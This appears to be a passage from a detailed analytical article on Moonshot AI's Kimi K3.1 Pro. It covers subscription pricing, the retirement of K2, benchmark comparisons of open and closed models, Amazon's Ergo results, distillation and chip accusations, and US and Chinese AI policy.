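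The API, Kimi Code and the Kimi subscription are separate products with separate accounts and billing. Customers can't spend API credit on a subscription or use a subscription's allowance through the API. API customers pay only for what they use and can start with $1. Moonshot adds its own instructions and tools to the apps, so their answers may differ from the API's.

Subscribers get one allowance for every five hours and another for the month. One user told 李 that an hour of normal use took 27% of the five-hour allowance and 1.07% of the monthly one. At that rate, the monthly allowance would last about 93 hours, or 25 five-hour allowances. Another subscriber, on the 199-yuan plan, used 70% of a five-hour allowance by asking the model to install one skill, an add-on that teaches it a particular kind of task.

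When Moonshot apologised on 26 October, it gave every subscriber back a quarter of the monthly allowance. Recorded usage fell from 60% to 35% for a subscriber who had used 60%, and to zero for one who had used 20%.

Needless sub-agents may not have been the only problem. 虎嗅 describes a Reddit user who asked for a simple 3D game without sub-agents and used up the allowance in about ten minutes. At 77 tokens per second, the model could have written only about 46,000 tokens in that time, worth less than 50 cents through the API. Either the allowance was very small, or most of it was used for something other than output, such as reprocessing a long input at every step.

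A flat monthly price doesn't suit agents well. 李 cites a Chinese government research institute's estimate that an agent uses 10 to 100 times as many tokens per task as an ordinary chatbot. Moonshot has also run short of computing power before, and temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers after K3's release in July. The economist Zhu Keli expects companies to move to a basic subscription with separate charges for heavy agent work. That would at least let subscribers see what a large job costs.

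### The retirement of K2

Moonshot closed the K2 models to new API customers on 31 October and plans to retire the whole series by the end of December. Existing customers can use them until then.

Customers who chose K2 for its price will lose the most. K2.6 cost $4 per million output tokens, and K3.1 Pro costs two and a half times as much. Even after K3 came out, Moonshot AI's *API pricing* help page recommended K2.6 to people worried about cost.

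K2.6 could also answer without reasoning first, according to Moonshot AI's developer guide, but the K3 models always reason, which could make simple jobs much more expensive. If a shop sorted 100,000 customer messages and needed only a five-token label for each, the output would cost $2 on K2.6 without reasoning. On K3.1 Pro, it would cost $205 if the model reasoned for just 200 tokens per message. Moonshot is developing a Flash version that might make such jobs cheaper, but it has not announced a release date.

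Programmers who pay for speed face a similar increase. Moonshot sold a fast version of K2.7 Code, a coding model, for $1.90 per million input tokens and $8 per million output tokens, according to LLM Reference's *Using Kimi K2.7-Code HighSpeed on Moonshot AI Kimi* (2026). K3.1 Pro Highspeed costs more than twice as much for both, but it is a stronger model with four times the context window.

The retirement applies only to Moonshot's own service. K2.6 is an open-weight model that fits on one H200 server, so customers can keep using it after December on their own machines or through another host.

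## The gap between open and closed models, and the American response

K3.1 Pro was 3 points behind the best closed model on the Intelligence Index in October and about 18 points behind by mid-November, although K3.1 Pro itself had not changed. On 3 December it matched the best closed model of 1 September, which put it about three months behind.

The gap in points compares two models on the same tests on the same day. The gap in days is how long ago a closed model first reached the open model's level. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) points out that these can give quite different impressions. In June, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the index, a level GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. But Claude Fable 5 was already at 60, so GLM-5.2 was also nine points behind the best model people could buy.

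### The gap in points

| Date | Best closed model | Its score | K3.1 Pro | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 October (old tests) | Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | 55 | 3 |
| 27 October (new tests) | Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | 46 | 12 |
| 28 October | Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 46 | 13 |
| Mid-November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 | about 47 | about 18 |

The gap grew by nine points when Artificial Analysis replaced several of its tests, and by about six more when Anthropic released a better model. K3.1 Pro and Opus 5.5 each gained one point, which did not affect the gap.

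Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place a day after the new tests came in, but only selected users had access to it (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). Claude Fable 5.2 then moved well ahead with 65 (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*). On 17 November, GPT-6.2 Astra came second, five points above GPT-6 Astra (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026), which puts it at about 62. A day later, Google's Gemini 4 Neon came third with 61 (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). It was Google's fourth model in seven weeks.

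EconoTimes reported on 4 December that K3.1 Pro was 11 to 12 points behind the leading closed models. This matches its gap to Opus 5.5 in late October. The gap to Fable 5.2 is 18 or 19 points, using the same K3.1 Pro scores.

The gap had also narrowed in July, when K3 came within three points of Claude Fable 5. It had grown to 12 points before K3.1 Pro arrived, according to *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, a column by 佘宗明 (2026) on the Chinese site ifeng. The columnist attributes the wider gap to a quiet period in China, when companies released only smaller "Flash" models while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released flagships. Changes to the index also contributed, since K3 did very badly on the new Terminal-Bench.

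Moonshot's release of the weights looks more important under the new tests, even though they lowered K3.1 Pro's score. On 27 October, the best models with published weights were DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, which both scored 32. Artificial Analysis noted that Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's small model, beat both with 36. When Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights eight days later, the gap between the best open-weight model and the leading model fell from 27 points to 13.

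Few people pay for the leading model, however, so it is often more useful to compare models at the same price. GPT-6.1 Sol has the same list price as K3.1 Pro and scored 55 on the new tests, nine points higher. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Sol, kept the price and scored 57. The main reason to choose K3.1 Pro is therefore its open weights, since a company that only wants API access can get a better general model for the same price, unless its work resembles the tasks K3.1 Pro is best at.

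Scores also depend on reasoning effort. Opus 5.5 scored 58 at maximum effort but only 35 at low effort, 11 points below K3.1 Pro's score at maximum effort.

### The gap in days

Raschka (2026) calculated the figure of 93 days in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, using the Artificial Analysis Progress Index. Artificial Analysis launched this second index on 27 October because scores from different versions of its Intelligence Index can't be compared. It estimates the new index with item response theory, which exam boards use to put different exam papers on one scale.

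In a common form of the method, each model has an ability *θ* and each task has a difficulty *b*:

chance of success = σ(*a* × (*θ* − *b*))

σ is the same function that K3's router uses, and *a* measures how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. When *a* is 1, a model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time, and a model whose ability is 2 above the difficulty succeeds about 88% of the time.

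A computer program finds the model abilities and test difficulties that best fit all the results. It can compare old and new tests because some models were run on both. Suppose a 2024 model solved 60% of an old test, and a 2026 model solved 95% of the old test and 30% of a new one. The new test must be much harder, so the program can estimate that the 2024 model would have solved very little of it, without that model being run again.

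K3.1 Pro scored 337 on this scale. Claude Fable 5.1 was the first publicly available closed model to score at least that much, and Artificial Analysis (2026) published its results for that model on 1 September. The lag depends on the date from which one looks back:

| Date | What happened | Days since Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 23 October | Moonshot opened K3.1 Pro through its API | 52 |
| 4 November | Moonshot published the weights | 64 |
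| 3 December | Raschka calculated the lag | 93 |

Moonshot needed 64 days to match Fable 5.1 with a downloadable model. EconoTimes' headline says that K3.1 Pro reached a proprietary American model's level "within 93 days", but that confuses the last two rows by including the 29 days after the release. The 93-day lag will grow by a day each day until someone publishes a better open-weight model.

The 64 days were short by historical standards. Raschka gives the lag at release for several well-known open-weight models:

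| Model | Developer | Lag when the weights came out (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon | 175 |

These five don't show a steady trend, since Llama 3.1 was almost as close in July 2024 as K3.1 Pro was this November. The lag can also change sharply depending on when closed models come out. If K3.1 Pro had scored only as high as Claude Fable 5, released in June, its lag at release would have been 148 days.

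A single number also describes a model's ability poorly when its strengths are uneven, as K3.1 Pro's are. It had the highest score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0 in October, but it scored 37% on the academic questions of HLE-Diamond, where Fable 5.1 scored 60%. Although the two models are level on average, someone choosing between them for medical questions should expect Fable 5.1 to do considerably better.

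### Why estimates of the lag differ

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into its *Epoch Capabilities Index*. It found that between January and May 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by an average of four months and eight points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier estimate was three months and seven points. Both estimates predate K3 and K3.1 Pro.

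The four-month and 64-day figures measure different things. For each day in the period, Epoch AI's *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* takes the best open-weight model available and finds the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. It then averages the daily results, so the months between open releases count too.

If an open-weight model comes out 64 days behind closed models, as K3.1 Pro did, and stays the best open model for 100 days, its lag rises from 64 to 163 days and averages about 114. Every new open model could therefore match K3.1 Pro's lag at release and still leave users nearly four months behind on average. K3's weights were 95 days behind in July, and by early November the level K3 had reached was more than six months old.

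The choice of tests can make an even bigger difference. On the Progress Index, OpenAI's GPT-4o led open models for 71 days, until Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, which was level with it. But SemiAnalysis found that open models took about seven months to match GPT-4o, doing so only in December 2024, when DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1 to GPT-4o's 95.5. SemiAnalysis averaged four benchmarks for each period, weighting them equally and setting the best result on each to 100.

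In June, Doubleword's *Prediction* compared open and closed models on 18 benchmarks that Artificial Analysis tracks. Open models' lag behind closed ones had fallen from 15 months to one or two on the coding index. It had grown moderately on most of the other benchmarks, and the average across all 18 stayed just under five months. The trend on one index implied that the lag would reach zero on 3 December 2026. On that day, Raschka calculated a lag of 93 days.

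K3.1 Pro continues the pattern Doubleword found. It is strongest in command-line coding, where software can easily check the results, and weakest in science and academic knowledge. An estimate that gives half its weight to coding will therefore put it much closer to the frontier than one based mainly on knowledge. Earlier in the year, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that other Chinese open models were four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking.

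Ordinary users might notice an even smaller gap. Arena, the company behind Agent Arena, also runs a ranking in which people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. In the week to 15 November, Gemini 4 Carbon led with a score of 1,526 and K3.1 Pro had 1,485, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026). On the usual Elo scale, people would prefer Gemini's answer about 56% of the time. K3 had 1,487, so Moonshot's three months of extra training apparently made no difference to these votes. Many of the questions are probably too easy to reveal differences between the models, and voters can reward an answer for its style.

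Unreleased models make the true gap in ability larger than public scores show. As Raschka notes, companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models. Artificial Analysis, for example, tested Fable 5.1 for Anthropic before its release. Moonshot also had K3.1 Pro before releasing it, so the lag between the two companies' research differs from the lag between their releases only if one of them holds its models back for longer. The difference between the true and public gaps matters more to governments, which may care about the best model in existence, than to businesses, which can only use what is on sale.

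The last source of disagreement is tuning to public benchmarks, which inflates a model's scores on them. Private tests are the best protection against this, and Amazon published results from one on 1 December.

### Amazon's comparison

Amazon (2026) released Ergo, an open-weight model, and compared it with K3.1 Pro, other open models and the leading closed ones. The last test in the table uses real tasks from Amazon's businesses, ranging from retail to chip design. Amazon kept these tasks out of Ergo's training.

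| Test | K3.1 Pro | Ergo | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 77.9 | 74.2 | 71.3 | 71.2 |
| AutomationBench-AA | 73.3 | 70.0 | 69.5 | 68.5 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 35.7 | 21.3 | 61.2 | 67.9 |
| Amazon's private tasks | 58.6 | 65.4 | 85.3 | 80.8 |

K3.1 Pro beat Opus 5.5 by almost seven points on DeepSWE, a public coding test, but trailed it by 27 points on Amazon's private tasks. This is the clearest sign so far that public benchmarks overstate how close K3.1 Pro is to the best closed models on unfamiliar work.

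This result doesn't prove tuning, because Amazon's tasks may be harder or need knowledge that K3.1 Pro lacks. Artificial Analysis also found the model strong on AA-Briefcase, another private benchmark. Amazon has invested in Anthropic, but it had little reason to exaggerate Opus's lead over its own new model. K3.1 Pro still beat the previous generation of closed models on Amazon's tasks, where GPT-5.5 scored 55.3 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 40.8.

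Amazon's results also suggest that Moonshot reported its scores honestly. Amazon ran DeepSWE itself and got 77.9 for K3.1 Pro, slightly above the 75.5 Moonshot reported. For Opus 5.5, Amazon's score was about three points below Moonshot's.

### The best open-weight model in December

K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model overall on 3 December. It scored 337 on the Progress Index, compared with 323 for Ergo, which had become the best American open-weight model two days earlier.

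K3.1 Pro doesn't lead on every test. Ergo beat it by about seven points on Amazon's private tasks, and Amazon also reports the top open-weight score, 31.5%, on the coding test FrontierSWE v2. Ergo's lead on the private tasks is less convincing than Opus's because Amazon designed Ergo for the kind of work its own businesses do, even if it kept the tasks themselves out of training. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is still ahead of K3.1 Pro on FrontierCode 2.0.

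EconoTimes' *Amazon’s Ergo Tops U.S. Open-Weight Agent Rankings at 1,108* (2026) places Ergo fourth among open-weight models and 32nd overall on agent tasks. This ranking is a better guide to Ergo's standing with users than Amazon's own table, although it came only days after Ergo's release.

### The accusations against Moonshot

The main American accusations predate K3.1 Pro. Constantin reports that in July the White House accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips. The accusation was a reaction to K3, but K3.1 Pro is built on K3's first stage of training, so if Moonshot used banned chips for that stage, the newer model benefited from them too.

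Moonshot hasn't disclosed the number or type of chips it used for K3, and outsiders can't work this out from the model's files. Purchase records, shipping documents or evidence from a data centre could show what hardware was used, and a government is much better placed to obtain those than a benchmark firm.

American companies and officials have also accused Chinese developers of distillation, which here means training a model on the answers of another company's model. A developer might send thousands of programming problems to Claude through ordinary accounts, record how it solves them, and train its own model to do the same. Anthropic and OpenAI don't allow customers to build competing models this way.

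佘宗明 describes a campaign against distillation in September and October, in which the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI took action, Anthropic made new complaints, and OpenAI published its first report on its efforts to stop the practice. The campaign concerned Chinese developers in general, and Moonshot's newest model at the time was K3.

佘宗明 quotes Moonshot's reply, which also concerned K3. A company representative said that K3 improved mainly through original changes to the architecture and was not a distilled copy of existing models. The changes included Kimi Delta Attention, Attention Residuals and the Stable LatentMoE design.

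These designs are clearly original, since Moonshot has published them and other developers have had to rewrite their software to run them. But that doesn't rebut the accusation of distillation, which is about the text a model learns from rather than its architecture. A company could invent a new kind of attention and still train on Claude's answers. The reply also doesn't address the chips.

佘宗明 offers a better argument. Anthropic and others had strengthened their defences against distillation by the autumn, but Moonshot still produced a much stronger model. If distillation had been the main source of Moonshot's progress, that progress should have slowed.

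This argument is somewhat persuasive, since most of K3.1 Pro's gains were on tasks that software can score, and reinforcement learning would produce such gains without help from a rival's model. However, Moonshot could have collected answers before the defences improved, or the defences may not work well. Usage records would be much stronger evidence either way. Anthropic and OpenAI could give the logs of the accounts they suspect to an independent investigator, who could look for links to Moonshot and compare the requests with Moonshot's training tasks.

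### American reactions to K3.1 Pro

Reactions to the model were mostly about its quality. Franzen wrote in the American publication VentureBeat that it looked to be "a historic release". Willison said it was the first time a model whose weights were open, or due to be opened, had scored so highly against the frontier. Both wrote within two days of the launch, when the gap on the index was 3 points. Willison's claim would have needed more qualification a week later.

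K3 had drawn similar attention in July, when Artificial Analysis observed that the top three models came from three different companies and were only three points apart.

A gap between the best open and closed models may not matter much to some customers. A company that uses a model to sort invoices, for example, gains nothing from its ability to do research-level physics. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) argues that many tasks already can't justify the price of Claude Fable 5.2, which costs $26.54 per task to run on the Intelligence Index.

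Their own benchmark, GDPx, concentrates on fields where they expect the best models to have the most effect. Its 206 tasks cover 11 fields, including chip design, biology, law and quantitative trading. GPT-6.2 Astra came first on GDPx, but Fable 5.2 leads the Intelligence Index, so even which closed model is best depends on the choice of tests.

American companies have responded by using Chinese models and by building open ones of their own. Cursor and DoorDash were using Kimi models before K3 came out. Amazon says its customers want open weights so that they can run a model on their own hardware or adapt it with their own data, the same advantages Moonshot advertises. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, about 40% as many as K3.1 Pro, so it should need much less memory if both models' weights are rounded to the same precision.

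Amazon's comparison includes two other American models of the same kind as Ergo: Meta's Muse Spark Open and Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling 2 Small. On Amazon's private tasks, Inkling scored 51.3 and Muse Spark Open 28.1, both below K3.1 Pro.

By Raschka's figures, the best American open-weight model on 3 December matched the level closed models had reached 177 days earlier, compared with 93 days for K3.1 Pro. An American government office that can't use closed or Chinese models is therefore roughly three months further behind than it would be with K3.1 Pro. That makes little difference for most office work, and Ergo was nearly level with K3.1 Pro on AutomationBench-AA.

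### Limits on computing

Washington's most direct way to slow Moonshot is to restrict its access to computing power. EconoTimes reported on 28 November that American limits on advanced AI computing could increase the time between Moonshot's releases from six months to 12 or more. Z.ai's GLM-5.5, which was due in November, might not come out until 2027.

The six months presumably refer to the gap between major models, since K2.5 came out in January and K3 in July. At that pace, K3's successor would come out in January 2027, and a 12-month gap would delay it until at least July 2027. Moonshot could still release improved versions in between, as it did with K3.1 Pro, but reinforcement learning on that scale also needs a lot of computing.

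Delays would increase the average lag even if Moonshot's next models were as close to the frontier on release as K3.1 Pro was. If each model arrived 64 days behind the frontier and remained the best open-weight model for six months, the average lag would be about five months. With 12 months between releases, it would be about eight months. Other developers would have the best open-weight model for some of that time, and Amazon isn't subject to the limits.

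Moonshot also needs chips to serve its customers, so a shortage would force it to choose between earning money from today's model and training the next one. It might publish the weights partly so that other hosts can serve the users it has no capacity for.

### The policy arguments

American policymakers have to deal with chips, copying and open weights together, and a measure that helps with one may do little about the others.

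| Policy | Argument for it | Argument against it |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict advanced computing | Fewer chips mean later and weaker models, and more time to prepare for what they can do. | Shortages push Chinese companies towards efficiency and towards Chinese chips. |
| Block distillation | Copying lets a rival skip expensive research that someone else paid for. | Stricter monitoring also affects honest customers, and a rival can make progress without copying. |
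| Discourage the use or release of powerful open weights | Nobody can recall the files, and users can remove the safeguards. | Users lose privacy and control, and depend more on a few closed companies. |
| Support American open-weight models | Customers get an alternative to Chinese models. | More powerful open models also reach criminals and rival states. |

K3's architecture is good evidence that the chip shortage pushed Moonshot towards efficiency, as its president has said. Moonshot publishes much of what it learns, so American companies can use it too. But efficiency and computing power multiply each other, so a company that gets 2.5 times as much from each chip would still do better with more chips. The innovations therefore don't show that the limits on chips have failed.

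The limits seem likely to gain the United States months rather than years. Even with the existing export controls, K3.1 Pro was only two months behind the best public closed model when its weights came out. Six extra months could be valuable if hospitals and software companies used stronger closed models to repair their systems before a comparable model became available to every attacker, but much less valuable if they didn't.

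According to Constantin, safety researchers have warned that safeguards on open models lag behind those on closed ones. This is the strongest reason for treating a downloadable model differently from an equally capable closed one. It applies equally to American open models, so replacing K3.1 Pro with Ergo would reduce dependence on China but would not make misuse harder.

An American ban on using Kimi would have a similar weakness. It could keep the model out of government offices and large companies, which follow such rules, but criminals would ignore it and could still download the files. Restrictions on computing affect the next model, but the American government cannot withdraw a model that has already been released.

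### China's draft export controls

Beijing could also slow open releases. On 16 October, a week before Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) that the draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but not access through websites, apps or APIs. The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases and would simplify licensing for new open-source releases.

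K3.1 Pro's weights are already public, so the exemption should protect them. Moonshot might need a licence to publish a later flagship. The simpler procedure suggests that Beijing wants open releases to continue, since they bring Chinese companies users and influence abroad, but officials could still block a release.

Chinese developers may also be setting their own limits. EconoTimes reported on 4 December on a document attributed to DeepSeek that sets three tiers for releasing models, based on how each model compares with the strongest open-weight model and with the best models in the world. The L1 tier allows a company to publish the weights under certain conditions. Moonshot's rule on hacking ability works in a similar way. Under rules like these, the choice of tests could decide whether a company publishes a model. K3.1 Pro was 3 points behind the frontier on one version of the Intelligence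 Index and, four days later, 12 points behind on the next version.
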